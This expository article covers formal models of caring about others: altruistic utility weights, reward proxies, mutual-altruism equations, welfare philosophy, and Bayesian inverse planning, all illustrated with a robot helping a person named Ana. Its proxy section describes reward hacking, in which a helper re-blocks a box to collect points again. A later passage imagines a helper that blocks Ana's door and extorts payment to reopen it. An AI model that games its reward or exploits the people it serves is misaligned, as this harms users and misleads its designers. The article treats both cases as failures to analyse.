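# Computational formalizations of caring about other agents' goals and wellbeing

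## What would it take for a machine to care about someone?

Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics, cognitive science and philosophy have tried to express concern for others in a form that a program can calculate with. Some add another agent's success to the quantity that a program tries to maximise. Others have the program work out what a person wants and help her get it, or have it keep as many possibilities open to her as it can. Some train programs with a bonus for the success of those around them, and some build the other's likely future condition into the program's own planning. This work is of practical interest for robots and software assistants that act around people, and of theoretical interest because anyone can check a definition that is precise enough to run.

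### Ana, the helper and the box

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to its situation, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. Its policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The helper is the agent that somebody is designing to care, the person is the one it is meant to help, and a bystander is anyone else its actions affect.

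Suppose Ana is standing in a hall with doors to a kitchen, a study and a garden. A box blocks the garden door, and she can't move it. The helper, a robot, can push the box aside, but the battery charge and time this takes are worth 1 to it. Reaching the room she wants is worth 4 to Ana, and failing to reach it is worth 0. The helper doesn't know which room she wants and gives each a one-in-three chance.

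These numbers are payoffs. An agent's payoff, written u, is how well an outcome goes for that agent, leaving out any concern it has for others. Its total utility, V, is its payoff plus whatever weight it gives to others:

$$V_{\text{helper}} = u_{\text{helper}} + a \times u_{\text{Ana}}$$

The altruistic weight a says how much a unit of Ana's payoff counts for the helper, relative to a unit of its own. At a = 0 Ana makes no difference to its choices, at a = 1 her payoff counts as much as its own, and below zero it gains from her losses. (The formula counts only Ana's payoff. If it counted her total utility, and she cared about the helper in return, each total would depend on the other.)

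Now the helper can compare its two actions by their expected value, the average over what might be true, weighted by probability. If it leaves the box, Ana gets her 4 in the two cases out of three where she wants the kitchen or the study, so V is a × 8/3 on average. If it pushes, she gets her 4 in every case and the helper loses 1, so V is a × 4 − 1. Pushing is better only if a × 4/3 exceeds 1, so a must be above 0.75. That is a high threshold for a small favour because two times in three the push does nothing for her. A helper that counts Ana's payoff at half its own leaves the box where it is.

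### Rewards and stand-ins

Many artificial agents never compute anything like V and instead learn from reward. A training algorithm lets the agent try actions, gives it a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The designer chooses the reward, and it need not match anyone's payoff. A designer who wanted a helper with a weight of 0.8 could in principle set the reward to u plus 0.8 times Ana's payoff. But she usually can't measure Ana's payoff, so she measures something related instead.

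A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what a designer wants. Large AI models are routinely trained on proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes training on a score built from human ratings, ratings by other AI systems or automatic checks, because the true objective can't be observed. A Goodhart failure happens when optimising a proxy raises the score but makes the thing it stands for worse. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. Inaccuracy alone is not enough for a Goodhart failure. The proxy may track its target well in ordinary cases and fail only in the unusual cases that optimisation favours.

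Suppose the designer gives the helper 3 points for every box it clears from a door, which is sensible because clear doors are good for Ana. Ana needs only one push, but the helper can shove the box back and clear it again all day, earning 3 more points for every two pushes.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows with a small example that no such loop is necessary. A text generator gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature on which the rare third answer does very well, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look sound to anyone who sampled the generator's ordinary output. But a system that picks the answer with the highest reward always gives the third one, which lowers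 average quality from about 0.74 to 0.4.

### Predicting Ana and valuing her

People who talk about machines that "understand" them often merge the question of whether an agent can predict another with the question of whether the other's fate counts in its choices. In the hall, the first depends on the probabilities the helper gives to the three rooms, and the second depends on the value of *a*.

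Prediction is very useful to a helper that already gives Ana some weight. If the helper learns that she wants the garden, the probability rises from 1/3 to 1, so the condition for pushing the box becomes a × 4 > 1, and any weight above 0.25 is enough. If it learns that she wants the kitchen, it correctly leaves the box alone at any weight. A helper with a = 0.5 therefore never pushes the box when it doesn't know her goal, but once it knows, it pushes exactly when doing so is useful.

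With a = 0, the same knowledge doesn't help Ana and can hurt her. Suppose a push can also slide the box in front of another door, again at a cost of 1. The helper learns that Ana wants the kitchen, blocks it, and offers to unblock it for 3.9. She pays. The helper has spent 2 and taken 3.9, and Ana is left with 0.1 instead of the 4 she would have had by walking straight in. A helper that couldn't tell what she wanted might have blocked the study and made nothing, so here better prediction makes the swindle profitable.

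Psychologists make a related distinction between cognitive empathy, the ability to infer what others think and feel, and affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Cognitive empathy overlaps with theory of mind, a model of what someone else believes, wants and will do. In *Against Empathy*, Paul Bloom uses psychopathy to show that someone can have cognitive empathy without much affective empathy. He says many people with the diagnosis read other minds very well, which makes them good manipulators and con men. This picture is popular, but the evidence for it is mixed. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, cite two recent meta-analyses that found significant deficits in both kinds of empathy, only slightly larger for the affective kind. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*,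 however, cites meta-analytic evidence that explicit understanding of others' emotions is intact. The distinction holds either way, because even one person who understands others' feelings without sharing them is enough to establish it.

People can also treat others well despite low empathy. Bloom cites the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's observation that autistic people typically score low on both kinds of empathy, yet show no tendency to exploit others and often hold strong moral codes. Bloom acknowledges that it is controversial whether they lack the capacity for empathy or don't use it. Sharing someone's feelings is also different from giving weight to their wellbeing. Bloom describes an older relative with cancer who valued doctors that took the time to understand him, but got the most from those who stayed calm when he was anxious. Such a doctor predicts well and acts for the patient's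 good without feeling what he feels. In the formula, a represents this concern, but no term represents the shared feeling.

### What there is to care about

Once the designer has decided that Ana's fate should count, she must still choose whether the agent should serve Ana's payoff, goals, options (how much Ana can do or bring about) or experienced wellbeing (how Ana's life feels to her). In the hall these more or less agree, because Ana wants a room, is better off in it, and will enjoy it, but in other situations they differ.

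On another evening, Ana, who is recovering from a drinking problem, asks the helper to hand down a bottle of whisky from a high shelf. She knows what it will do to her. A helper that serves her goals, and takes the request as the goal, fetches the bottle. One that protects her options would put the bottle within reach alongside everything else and leave the choice to her, and would not lock the cupboard. If it looks months ahead, it may decide differently, since a relapse could remove far more options than the bottle adds. A helper that tracks her experienced wellbeing has to weigh a pleasant evening against a bad week. A helper that serves her payoff acts on the score its designer defined, so if the designer scored health, it leaves the whisky on the shelf.

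The designer has to decide what payoff measures, and philosophers have long argued about what it should measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the candidates into hedonist theories (the balance of pleasure over pain), desire theories (getting what one wants) and objective list theories (certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants them). Payoff means experienced wellbeing under a hedonist theory and something close to goals under a desire theory.

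Goals need interpreting too. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams thought it natural to say that the man has no reason to drink it, although he thinks he has. A good goal-serving helper would act on his wish for gin over his wish for whatever is in the bottle. Ana, though, has her facts about the whisky right. Williams allowed that someone might lack all interest in what he needs, not because of any false belief, and that no amount of reflection from his existing motives might change this. In that case, Williams said, the man has no reason to pursue it, at least in the sense of "reason" that ties reasons to motives. He added that we seldom know we are facing such a case, and that when we tell a reluctant patient he has reason to take his medicine, we usually suspect that at some level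 he wants to be well. A goal-serving helper can refuse Ana the whisky on the same suspicion, but if the suspicion is wrong, the helper has no grounds left for refusing.

Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, argues that a person's good differs from what she values, even on reflection. Someone with depression may prefer to stay in bed while agreeing that an evening with friends would be better for him. If a person's good and her values were the same, he says, people could not knowingly sacrifice their own good for something they value more, except through weakness of will. He proposes that what is good for someone is what it makes sense to want for her insofar as one cares about her. On this view, a designer cannot define care by first looking up the person's welfare, because welfare is itself defined in terms of care. Darwall also gives a difficult case for accounts based on experienced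 wellbeing, in which a novelist happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people who care about the novelist could agree on every fact and still disagree over whether the belief is good for him.

One approach is to avoid inferring people's goals or welfare. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) works from people's power to reach goals in general, and contrasts this with methods that form beliefs about their actual goals. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) objects to fixed targets of any kind. It holds that human values take shape within care, so there is no finished set for a machine to infer. It also argues that good caregiving aims to make others capable of caring for things themselves, and that a system that serves every wish may leave people passive, much as an indulgent parent spoils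 a child. The paper concedes that caring is morally neutral in itself, since drug cartels also care about their operations.

### For her own sake

A helper may push the box without caring about Ana at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* (2016) reserves the word for behaviour motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake, rather than as a means to something else. Philosophers make this precise with the idea of an ultimate desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, someone wants an espresso, believes the best one is at a bar on Main Street, and so wants to go to Main Street. The desire to go to Main Street is instrumental, since it exists only because of the desire for espresso and the belief about the bar. Chains like this have to stop somewhere, and the desires where they stop are ultimate.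 On this account, altruism requires an ultimate desire for another's well-being.

Two helpers in the hall both push the box. One has a weight of 0.8, while the other has a weight of 0 but expects a tip of 2 from Ana for pushing it. An observer couldn't tell them apart, but without the tip only the first would still push.

According to the encyclopedia, an act can be altruistic even if its motives are mixed, as when someone drives carefully past a playground both because she cares about the children and because she fears prosecution. It distinguishes a weak sense of altruism, in which another's good is at least part of the motive, from a strong sense, in which the agent acts despite expecting to lose by it. A helper with a weight of 0.01 is altruistic only in the weak sense, because it would clear Ana's door if pushing carried no penalty but not if the penalty were 1.

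A helper can maximise its own V without merely pleasing itself. An old objection is that the strong kind of caring doesn't exist, because a helper that maximises V is maximising its own V and so only pleasing itself. The human version of this argument is that whatever we desire, we are really after our own satisfaction. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a parent who sets money aside so that her children will prosper after her death, when their prosperity can't satisfy her. The objection is even easier to answer for the helper, because V is just a ranking of outcomes, nothing in the arithmetic requires the helper to enjoy a highly ranked one, and its own payoff falls by 1 when it pushes the box.

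Care as a means to an agent's own ends can be hard to spot because it may look generous for a long time. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that agents with bodies that try to keep their own future options open over long periods can come to protect other agents' options too, since coordinated agents can achieve far more than isolated or hostile ones. This proposal is theoretical, though plausible for animals that live in groups. But the agent protects others because of what they contribute to its own prospects, so it is hard to see what would protect Ana if she were too frail or erratic to coordinate with.

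A machine that learns to help others through reward may be altruistic only in a qualified sense. The philosophers Piccinini and Schulz, whose 2019 argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, consider a desire's origin as well as its aim. If an organism has an ultimate desire for another's well-being only because having that desire brought rewards, they still count the desire as altruistic, but in a "non-classical" way, with a taint of egoism from its origin. A reward-trained helper seems to fit this description. The comparison is loose because their framework rests on evolutionary fitness, whereas a robot has no descendants, and a high reward changes its policy whether or not it benefits the robot.

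Darwall argues that caring about someone takes more than an ultimate desire for their good. Such a desire might arise by mere association, he says, in the way Mill thought people come to want money for itself, and it could then involve no concern for the person. Someone who cares about a friend in misery feels sad on the friend's behalf, whereas an unmet desire alone would explain only frustration. The term a × u in the helper's formula looks much like this bare desire. It leads the helper to move the box, but if the box is stuck and Ana, who wanted the garden, turns back, the only effect on a helper with a weight of 0.8 is that V is 3.2 lower than it would have been.

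## Can one agent's utility include another's without going in circles?

Ana's utility may include concern for the helper, so that she is sorry when its battery runs down. If the helper's utility in turn includes her total utility, and not just her payoff, neither total seems to have a value until the other does. Economists encountered this regress when modelling families, whose members care about each other's happiness as well as their own consumption.

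### Solving the loop

Call the helper agent 1 and Ana agent 2. The helper gives Ana's total utility a weight of a, and she gives its total a weight of b:

$$V_1 = u_1 + aV_2, \qquad V_2 = u_2 + bV_1$$

These are two equations in two unknowns, so nobody has to travel round the circle to find the answer. Putting the second equation into the first gives V₁ = u₁ + au₂ + abV₁, and collecting the V₁ terms gives

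$$V_1 = \frac{u_1 + a u_2}{1 - ab}, \qquad V_2 = \frac{u_2 + b u_1}{1 - ab}$$

Suppose the helper's payoff is 10, Ana's is 4 and both weights are 0.5. Then V₁ is 12/0.75 = 16 and V₂ is 9/0.75 = 12. The pair is a fixed point, meaning that each value can be computed from the other: 10 plus half of 12 is 16, and 4 plus half of 16 is 12.

Travelling round the circle leads to the same place. Start from the bare payoffs, 10 and 4, and let each agent add half of the other's latest total. The totals become 12 and 9, then 14.5 and 10, then 15 and 11.25, and they close in on 16 and 12. In symbols, each full trip multiplies what came before by ab:

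$$V_1 = (u_1 + a u_2)\,(1 + ab + (ab)^2 + (ab)^3 + \dots)$$

For positive weights, this geometric series adds up to 1/(1 − ab) if ab is below 1, and grows without limit otherwise.

If both weights rise to 1.2, ab is 1.44 and the series has no sum. The equations still have a solution, with V₁ = 14.8/(−0.44), or about −33.6, and V₂ about −36.4. Both totals are negative even though both payoffs are positive, and an extra unit of payoff for the helper lowers its total by about 2.3. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, describe the same breakdown with weights of 2, and use the economist David Pearce's term "coherence" for the property that such a system lacks. Carreon-Jimenez, MacDonald and colleagues call the breakdown a paradox of love, since a weight of 1 or more means caring about someone at least as much as about oneself, as Romeo and Juliet did.

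The minus sign probably means that the equations no longer describe love, rather than that the outcome is tragic. No sequence of reactions to each other's happiness leads to −33.6. A helper that solved the equations and then picked whatever action raised V₁ would choose actions that make itself and Ana worse off. A linear equation solver returns −33.6 just as it returns 16, so a designer who uses this form has to check ab separately.

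When ab is exactly 1, there is usually no answer. *Games of Love and Hate* repeats an example of Pearce's in which each person's utility is 1 plus the other's, which would require V₁ to equal V₁ + 2. It also gives an example with two answers. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both can be at 0 or both at 1, so the same couple could be unhappy or happy. The unhappy answer is unstable. If both start at 0.01 instead of 0, taking square roots repeatedly moves them to 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and on towards 1.

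The condition limits only the product of the weights, so the helper can give Ana's utility a weight of 2 if she gives the helper's utility a weight below 0.5. A discussion post, *Taking into account another's preferences*, gives "I don't know, what do you want to do?" as an everyday example of what goes wrong when both care too much.

### More than two agents

With many agents, let aᵢⱼ be the weight that agent i gives to agent j's total utility, and put these weights in a table A with zeros on the diagonal. Then

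$$V = u + AV, \qquad V = (I - A)^{-1}u = (I + A + A^2 + \dots)\,u$$

where V and u list everyone's totals and payoffs and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The A term holds direct concern, A² holds concern that passes through one intermediary, and so on.

So an agent can care about someone to whom it gives no direct weight. Suppose agent 1 cares about agent 2 at 0.5, agent 2 cares about agent 3 at 0.5, and there are no other ties. Then V₂ = u₂ + 0.5u₃, and V₁ = u₁ + 0.5u₂ + 0.25u₃. Agent 1 indirectly gives agent 3 a weight of 0.25, although the two may never meet. Simon and colleagues call this a provocative trait of such models. It seems right for people, who often care what happens to a friend's child. To know what a machine that cares about Ana values, its designer has to know whom Ana cares about, and whom those people care about.

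*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) generalizes the two-agent test by showing that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices covers well-behaved systems of this kind, including endless chains of generations. A matrix has a dominant diagonal if each diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the rest of its row combined, possibly after a change in the units for each agent's utility. The diagonal entries of I − A are all 1, so without a change of units, the weights that each agent gives to everyone else must add up to less than 1. A helper who gives Ana a weight of 2 fails this test. But if Ana gives the helper a weight of 0.4, measuring the helper's utility in units 2.25 times as large changes the weights to 0.89 and 0.9, and the system passes. Simon and colleagues note that economists know an equivalent test, the Hawkins–Simon condition, from models of industries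 that use each other's products.

Even small weights can make the system break down when the group is large. If eleven agents each give a weight of 0.09 to each of the other ten, each agent's weights sum to 0.9 and the system is sound. At 0.11 they sum to 1.1, and raising everyone's payoff lowers every agent's total. Even at 0.09, each agent counts every other agent's payoff at about 0.47 of its own, because it also values the effect of that payoff on the remaining nine. As the weights approach 0.1, that ratio approaches 1. So in a uniform group, the system breaks down at the point where each agent would count everyone's payoff equally.

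Simon and colleagues offer a simpler arrangement for groups such as a team of volunteers, in which the group is added as an extra agent. Members don't care about each other directly. Each cares about the group's success, which depends partly on how well the members are doing. The system is coherent if the products of each member's weight on the group and the group's weight on that member add up to less than 1. However, members cannot have their own favourites, because each must rank the importance of the others' wellbeing in the same order as the group does.

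### Her payoff or her total?

Simon and colleagues distinguish specific altruism, concern for the other's payoff, from general altruism, concern for the other's total utility. With two agents, positive weights and ab below 1, both lead to the same choices in the additive form. General altruism only multiplies every outcome's score by the same positive factor, 1/(1 − ab), so the highest-scoring outcome stays the same. In the hall, the helper's threshold for pushing the box therefore stays at 0.75 however much Ana cares about the helper.

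Ana's weight, b, doesn't change the decision, although the discussion post describes an intuition that it ought to. Her affection magnifies the cost and the benefit of the push by the same factor. When the push costs the helper 1, Ana is sorry about it, and the helper minds that she is sorry. Her gain from the open door is magnified through the same loop.

Caring about another agent's total utility and caring only about its payoff can lead to different choices once there is a third agent. Suppose agent 1 in the chain above can give up 1 unit of payoff to raise agent 3's payoff by 5. If agent 1 puts a weight of 0.5 on agent 2's total utility, the gift is worth 1.25 to it, so it gives. If it puts the same weight on agent 2's payoff alone, the gift is worth nothing to it. A designer could reproduce the first agent with payoff weights of 0.5 on agent 2 and 0.25 on agent 3, so total-utility concern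 adds no new kind of behaviour here. But the same weight means different things in the two forms, so copying it from one to the other produces a different agent.

Simon and colleagues' own two-person model makes each total an average, with weights that sum to one:

$$V_1 = \alpha_1 u_1 + (1-\alpha_1)V_2, \qquad V_2 = \alpha_2 u_2 + (1-\alpha_2)V_1$$

Here α is the share each person gives to their own payoff. The solution is

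$$V_1 = \frac{\alpha_1 u_1 + (1-\alpha_1)\alpha_2 u_2}{1-(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)}$$

and likewise for V₂. With both shares at 2/3 and payoffs of 10 and 4, the totals are 8.5 and 5.5. Averages cannot run away, so the only failure is the case where both shares are zero, V₁ equals V₂, and nothing determines either. Simon and colleagues also show that the two people's totals don't merge into one. They coincide only where the payoffs do, so even devoted couples can disagree about what to do.

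In the averaging form, Ana's feelings for the helper do affect its choices. Suppose the helper puts a weight of 2/3 on its own payoff and 1/3 on Ana's total. If she cares only for herself, the helper counts her payoff half as much as its own. If she weights her own payoff and the helper's total in the same way, the helper counts her payoff only a third as much as its own, because less of her total now depends on her payoff. A designer could choose the averaging form for tidiness without noticing that it makes the helper give less weight to people who care about it.

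Some object that counting totals counts the same good twice. Simon and colleagues report an argument from the decision analysts Bell and Keeney, who describe a couple having a meal. She enjoys it, which pleases him, which pleases her, and so on forever. Bell and Keeney conclude that each person's utility should include only the other's payoff. Simon and colleagues reply that one can solve directly for the values that satisfy both equations instead of adding up the rounds. They extend this to curved functions, where a local solution exists unless the two people's sensitivities to each other multiply to exactly 1. They also think totals are closer to the spirit of respecting someone's preferences, since those preferences may include other people. Solving the equations avoids the infinite sum, but a third party who adds the two totals together, as a planner might, does count the same good twice.

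### A common scale

An altruistic weight has no meaning until the units of utility are fixed. If Ana's payoff for reaching her room were 40 instead of 4, and still 0 otherwise, she would make the same choices, because they depend only on how her outcomes compare with each other. But a helper with a weight of 0.5, which left the box alone before, would now push it, because 0.5 × 40/3 is well above 1. Saying that the helper values Ana's payoff "half as much as its own" therefore assumes that a unit of her payoff is comparable with a unit of the helper's, and her choices among her own options can't establish that. Simon and colleagues say that every model of altruistic preference relies on some such comparison, which some economists think is impossible. They rely on it only for comparisons within one individual's preferences. Weights that experimenters estimate from people's choices, or that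 designers put into a learning agent's reward, also depend on the units. The coherence test doesn't, because multiplying one agent's utility by ten divides one weight by ten and multiplies the other by ten, so their product ab stays the same.

Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, give an example in which a parent's choice depends on which numbers are used to represent the child's preference. The parent chooses between option 1, worth 1 to the parent, and option 0, worth nothing. The child prefers option 0, which can be represented by giving option 0 a utility of 0 and option 1 any negative utility. If the parent adds the child's utility to its own, it takes option 1 when that negative number is −0.5 and option 0 when it is −2.

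Their remedy is to leave utilities out. They describe the parent as a function that takes the child's ranking of the options and returns the ranking the parent will act on. One such function ignores the child, another copies the child's ranking, and another adds up points from both rankings. As an example of the last, suppose the parent alone would rank three options x, y, z, and the child ranks them y, z, x. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, x scores 4, y scores 5 and z scores 3, so the parent switches from x to y. If each of the child's points counts for only 0.4, the parent stays with x, which scores 3.4 to y's 3.2.

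Dziewulski and Woźny define one parent as more altruistic than another if the child always prefers the first parent's choices, whatever the child's preferences are. They call a parent altruistic if that parent is more altruistic than a purely self-centred one with the same core preferences, meaning those the parent would follow if the child were indifferent. They prove that this is equivalent to obeying the Pareto principle, so the parent follows the core preferences and the child's preferences wherever the two agree.

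The definition has the advantage of needing only choices and rankings, but it is weak. "More altruistic" here includes "equally altruistic", so even the self-centred parent counts as an altruist. That parent never acts against a preference it shares with the child, but it never gives anything up. The definition therefore rules out spite but not indifference. Rankings also leave out how strong preferences are, so a helper that knew only Ana's ranking of the rooms couldn't tell whether her wish for the garden was mild or desperate. The definition also assumes that the parent knows the child's preferences exactly and that the child has no influence on the parent.

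### Counting concern twice

A planner deciding for a group has to choose whether to count people's concern for each other as a benefit. In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who share a home and can rent a larger one for an extra $250 a month. The larger home has a study that Alice values at $100 and a lounge that Bob values at $100, and each would also pay $50 for the other to have their room. The benefits total $300 if the planner includes what they would pay for each other, so they should move, but only $200 if the planner counts just the value each places on their own room, so they should stay.

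If they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and so loses $25. Each also cares about the other's loss at half weight, which adds a further loss of $12.50. The move looked worth $50 overall but leaves both worse off. The mistake was to count each one's pleasure in the other's new room but not their regret at the other's higher rent.

The effect could be large in public decisions. Bergstrom cites a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in which respondents in Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

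Bergstrom proves that if people care about others' good as those others see it, any project whose total private value exceeds its cost could leave everyone better off, with a suitable way of sharing the cost. But a project can also leave everyone better off when its private values sum to a loss. A rich parent may welcome a scheme that takes $10 from her and gives her poor son $9, though giving him the money directly would be better. The rule also weakens when people care only about particular parts of others' good. Bergstrom reports Jones-Lee's result that if people care specifically about others' safety, the right measure lies between the private values and the full altruistic ones.

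Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, reaches private values in a different way. Suppose a planner has only to decide whether Ana has a whisky tonight, which doesn't affect anyone else's situation, but her relatives would rather she didn't. Under a principle Mori calls individual sovereignty, the planner must side with Ana because only her outcome is at stake.

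Mori assumes that each person's utility splits into a part about their own outcome and a part about everyone else's, so nobody cares how their own luck correlates with other people's. The planner defers to each person in turn, so the planner doesn't care about this correlation either. The planner's utility must therefore be a sum of one term for each person's outcome, and each term must follow that person's self-regarding part. Mori concludes that, even in decisions that affect many people at once, the planner maximises a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities, in which people's concern for each other can influence only the weights.

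Mori suggests setting those weights from the trade-offs people already make when they give things up for others, by taking the geometric mean of everyone's ratios. This also provides a common scale. Suppose two people each count the other's payoff at half their own. The ratio of the second person's weight to the first's is 0.5 for the first person and 2 for the second. The geometric mean is 1, so the planner counts them equally. If the second person instead counts the first's payoff at only one-eighth of their own, the ratios are 0.5 and 8, with a geometric mean of 2. The planner now gives the more selfish person double weight, which rewards caring less and would tempt people to understate their concern.

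Mori drops the usual requirement that a planner approve whatever everyone prefers. He also reports an opposing result by Eden and Piacquadio (2026), who keep the requirement. In their model, any planner who responds positively to each person's overall utility is guided almost entirely by what people want for others. So a designer who wants an assistant to serve a household fairly has to decide which takes priority, unanimous wishes or each person's control over their own affairs.

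### Is more altruism always better?

As two people care more about each other, their disagreement over how to divide something can shrink and then grow again. Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* is a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. Suppose they have ten plates to divide, each one's payoff is the square root of the plates eaten, and each gives the other's payoff a weight of a. At a = 0.5, each wants eight plates and would leave the other two. At a = 1, they agree on five each. At a = 2, they disagree again because each wants the other to have eight. *Mutually altruistic trends in resources allocation* uses Bergstrom's example and argues that the kind of transition point he found occurs for utility functions in general.

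Selfish agents can also end up better off than altruistic ones. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple game to argue that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish agents would not have. Suppose two flatmates can each cook for themselves or for the other. If both cook for themselves, each gets exactly the meal they like, worth 3. If both cook for the other, each gets a slightly wrong meal, worth 2.5. If both cook for the same person, that person gets two meals, worth 4, and the other gets none, worth 0. Selfish flatmates always cook for themselves, for a total of 6. Flatmates who put a weight of 1 on each other's payoff can get stuck cooking for each other, for a total of 5, because if either switched alone, the other would go hungry and the total would fall to 4.

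The same paper claims that welfare can fall even without a coordination problem, when agents care somewhat about others but more about themselves. In an example constructed to show how, Marta can support her brother Luis or not, and Luis can live carefully or spend freely.

| | Marta's payoff | Luis's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support, careful | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Support, careful | 8 | 9 | 17 |
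| Support, spends freely | −1 | 14 | 13 |
| No support, spends freely | 10 | −9 | 1 |

If both are selfish, Marta never gives support, because it always costs her. Luis, with nobody behind him, is careful. The total is 14.

Now suppose each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.5. Marta then supports Luis whatever he does, because support raises her score from 12 to 12.5 if he is careful and from 5.5 to 6 if he spends freely. Luis knows this, and he spends freely because that gives him 14 − 0.5 = 13.5, while being careful gives him 9 + 4 = 13. Their payoffs total 13, which is less than when neither cared. At a weight of 1, Luis would count Marta's loss in full and live carefully, and the total would be 17.

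The dip occurs only because Marta cares enough to rescue Luis but Luis doesn't care enough to spare her. With these payoffs, that happens only for weights between about 0.48 and 0.56. How often real relationships fall into such a range is an empirical question, but the example refutes the idea that slightly raising everyone's altruistic weight must help.

Gary Becker's 1974 rotten kid theorem shows the opposite possibility, in which one caring person makes a selfish one behave well. *Rotten kids and altruism*, by Collins, describes a parent who cares about the children and gives them money, and one child who would like to harm the others. Suppose the parent has 60 and two children, Max and Nora, have 20 each. The parent gives until all three have 33.3. Max could gain 10 by doing something that makes Nora lose 15. The family would then have 95 instead of 100, and after the parent evened things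 out again, Max would have 31.7 instead of 33.3, so he leaves Nora alone even though he doesn't care about her.

This depends on the parent acting last and having enough to give. With only 5 to hand out, the parent couldn't undo the damage, and Max would go ahead. It also depends on money being able to even out the payoffs, which fails if Max's gain is something like idleness. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) examines the exact conditions, on which Bergstrom and others had made competing claims. Dijkstra points out that the altruist can also be a government that maximises welfare, with selfish citizens in place of the children.

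## Can a machine help by working out what someone wants?

The formulas for mutual concern assume everyone's payoffs are known. The helper in the hall doesn't know which room Ana wants, and at an altruistic weight of 0.5 that ignorance stops it from pushing the box. But Ana's behaviour is evidence of what she wants. If she starts walking towards the garden door, she probably wants the garden, and inverse planning is a way to calculate that probability.

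### From a step to a goal

Planning goes from a goal to actions. Inverse planning runs the other way: for each goal Ana might have, the helper works out how likely she would be to act as she did. It therefore needs a model of how people choose. People mostly do what serves their goals, but not reliably, and a common way to model this is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(\text{step} \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(\text{step}, \text{goal}))}{\sum_{\text{all steps}} \exp(\beta\, Q(\text{step}', \text{goal}))}$$

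Q measures how good a step is for reaching the goal. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly Ana favours better steps. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best one.

Suppose Ana can step towards any of the three doors. A step the wrong way wastes two steps, one out and one back, so its Q is 2 lower than that of the right step. If β is 1.04, exp(2β) is about 8, so she is about 8 times as likely to take the right step as either wrong one. She therefore steps towards the garden door with a probability of about 0.8 if she wants the garden, and about 0.1 if she wants one of the other rooms.

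The helper also needs a prior, the probability it gives each goal before seeing anything, which here is one in three. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of the observed step under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After one step towards the garden door,

$$P(\text{garden} \mid \text{step}) = \frac{0.8 \times \frac13}{0.8 \times \frac13 + 0.1 \times \frac13 + 0.1 \times \frac13} = 0.8$$

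This updated probability is the posterior. A second step in the same direction raises it to 0.97.

The posterior depends on both assumptions. If Ana goes into the garden only one evening in ten, and otherwise chooses equally between the kitchen and the study, the same step gives only 0.47. If the helper assumes that β is 3, a single step gives 0.995, so the helper would be almost certain of her goal even if she were only stepping around a rug.

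### Pushing, asking and waiting

The helper uses the posterior to choose the action with the highest expected value. At a weight of 0.5, pushing the box is now worth 0.5 × 4 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the helper, more than the 1 it loses by pushing, so it pushes. Before the step, the push was worth only 0.67.

It could also ask her. If she answers truthfully, the helper pushes only when she wants the garden, so it gains 2 − 1 = 1 in that case and loses nothing otherwise. The table compares this with pushing at once. The values are relative to leaving the box alone and subtract nothing for asking.

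| What the helper has seen | Probability of garden | Push now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| One step towards the garden | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Two steps towards the garden | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

At the start the question is worth 0.33, because without it the best choice is to do nothing. Its value falls to 0.2 after Ana's first step and 0.03 after her second. If interrupting her carries a penalty of 0.1, the helper should ask early or not at all. Waiting to see her first step is worth 0.2, which is less than asking at the start with no penalty but more than asking then with a penalty of 0.15.

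The question that removes the most uncertainty isn't always the best one to ask. At the start, "Do you want the kitchen?" is as informative as "Do you want the garden?", but it is worth nothing to this helper. If she says yes, the box stays where it is, and if she says no, the chance that she wants the garden rises to one half, where the push only breaks even.

### Plans that go wrong

Ana is walking towards the garden door even though it is blocked by a box she can't move. An observer who assumes that people only pursue goals they can reach would rule out the garden as her goal. But she may not have noticed the box, or she may be counting on help.

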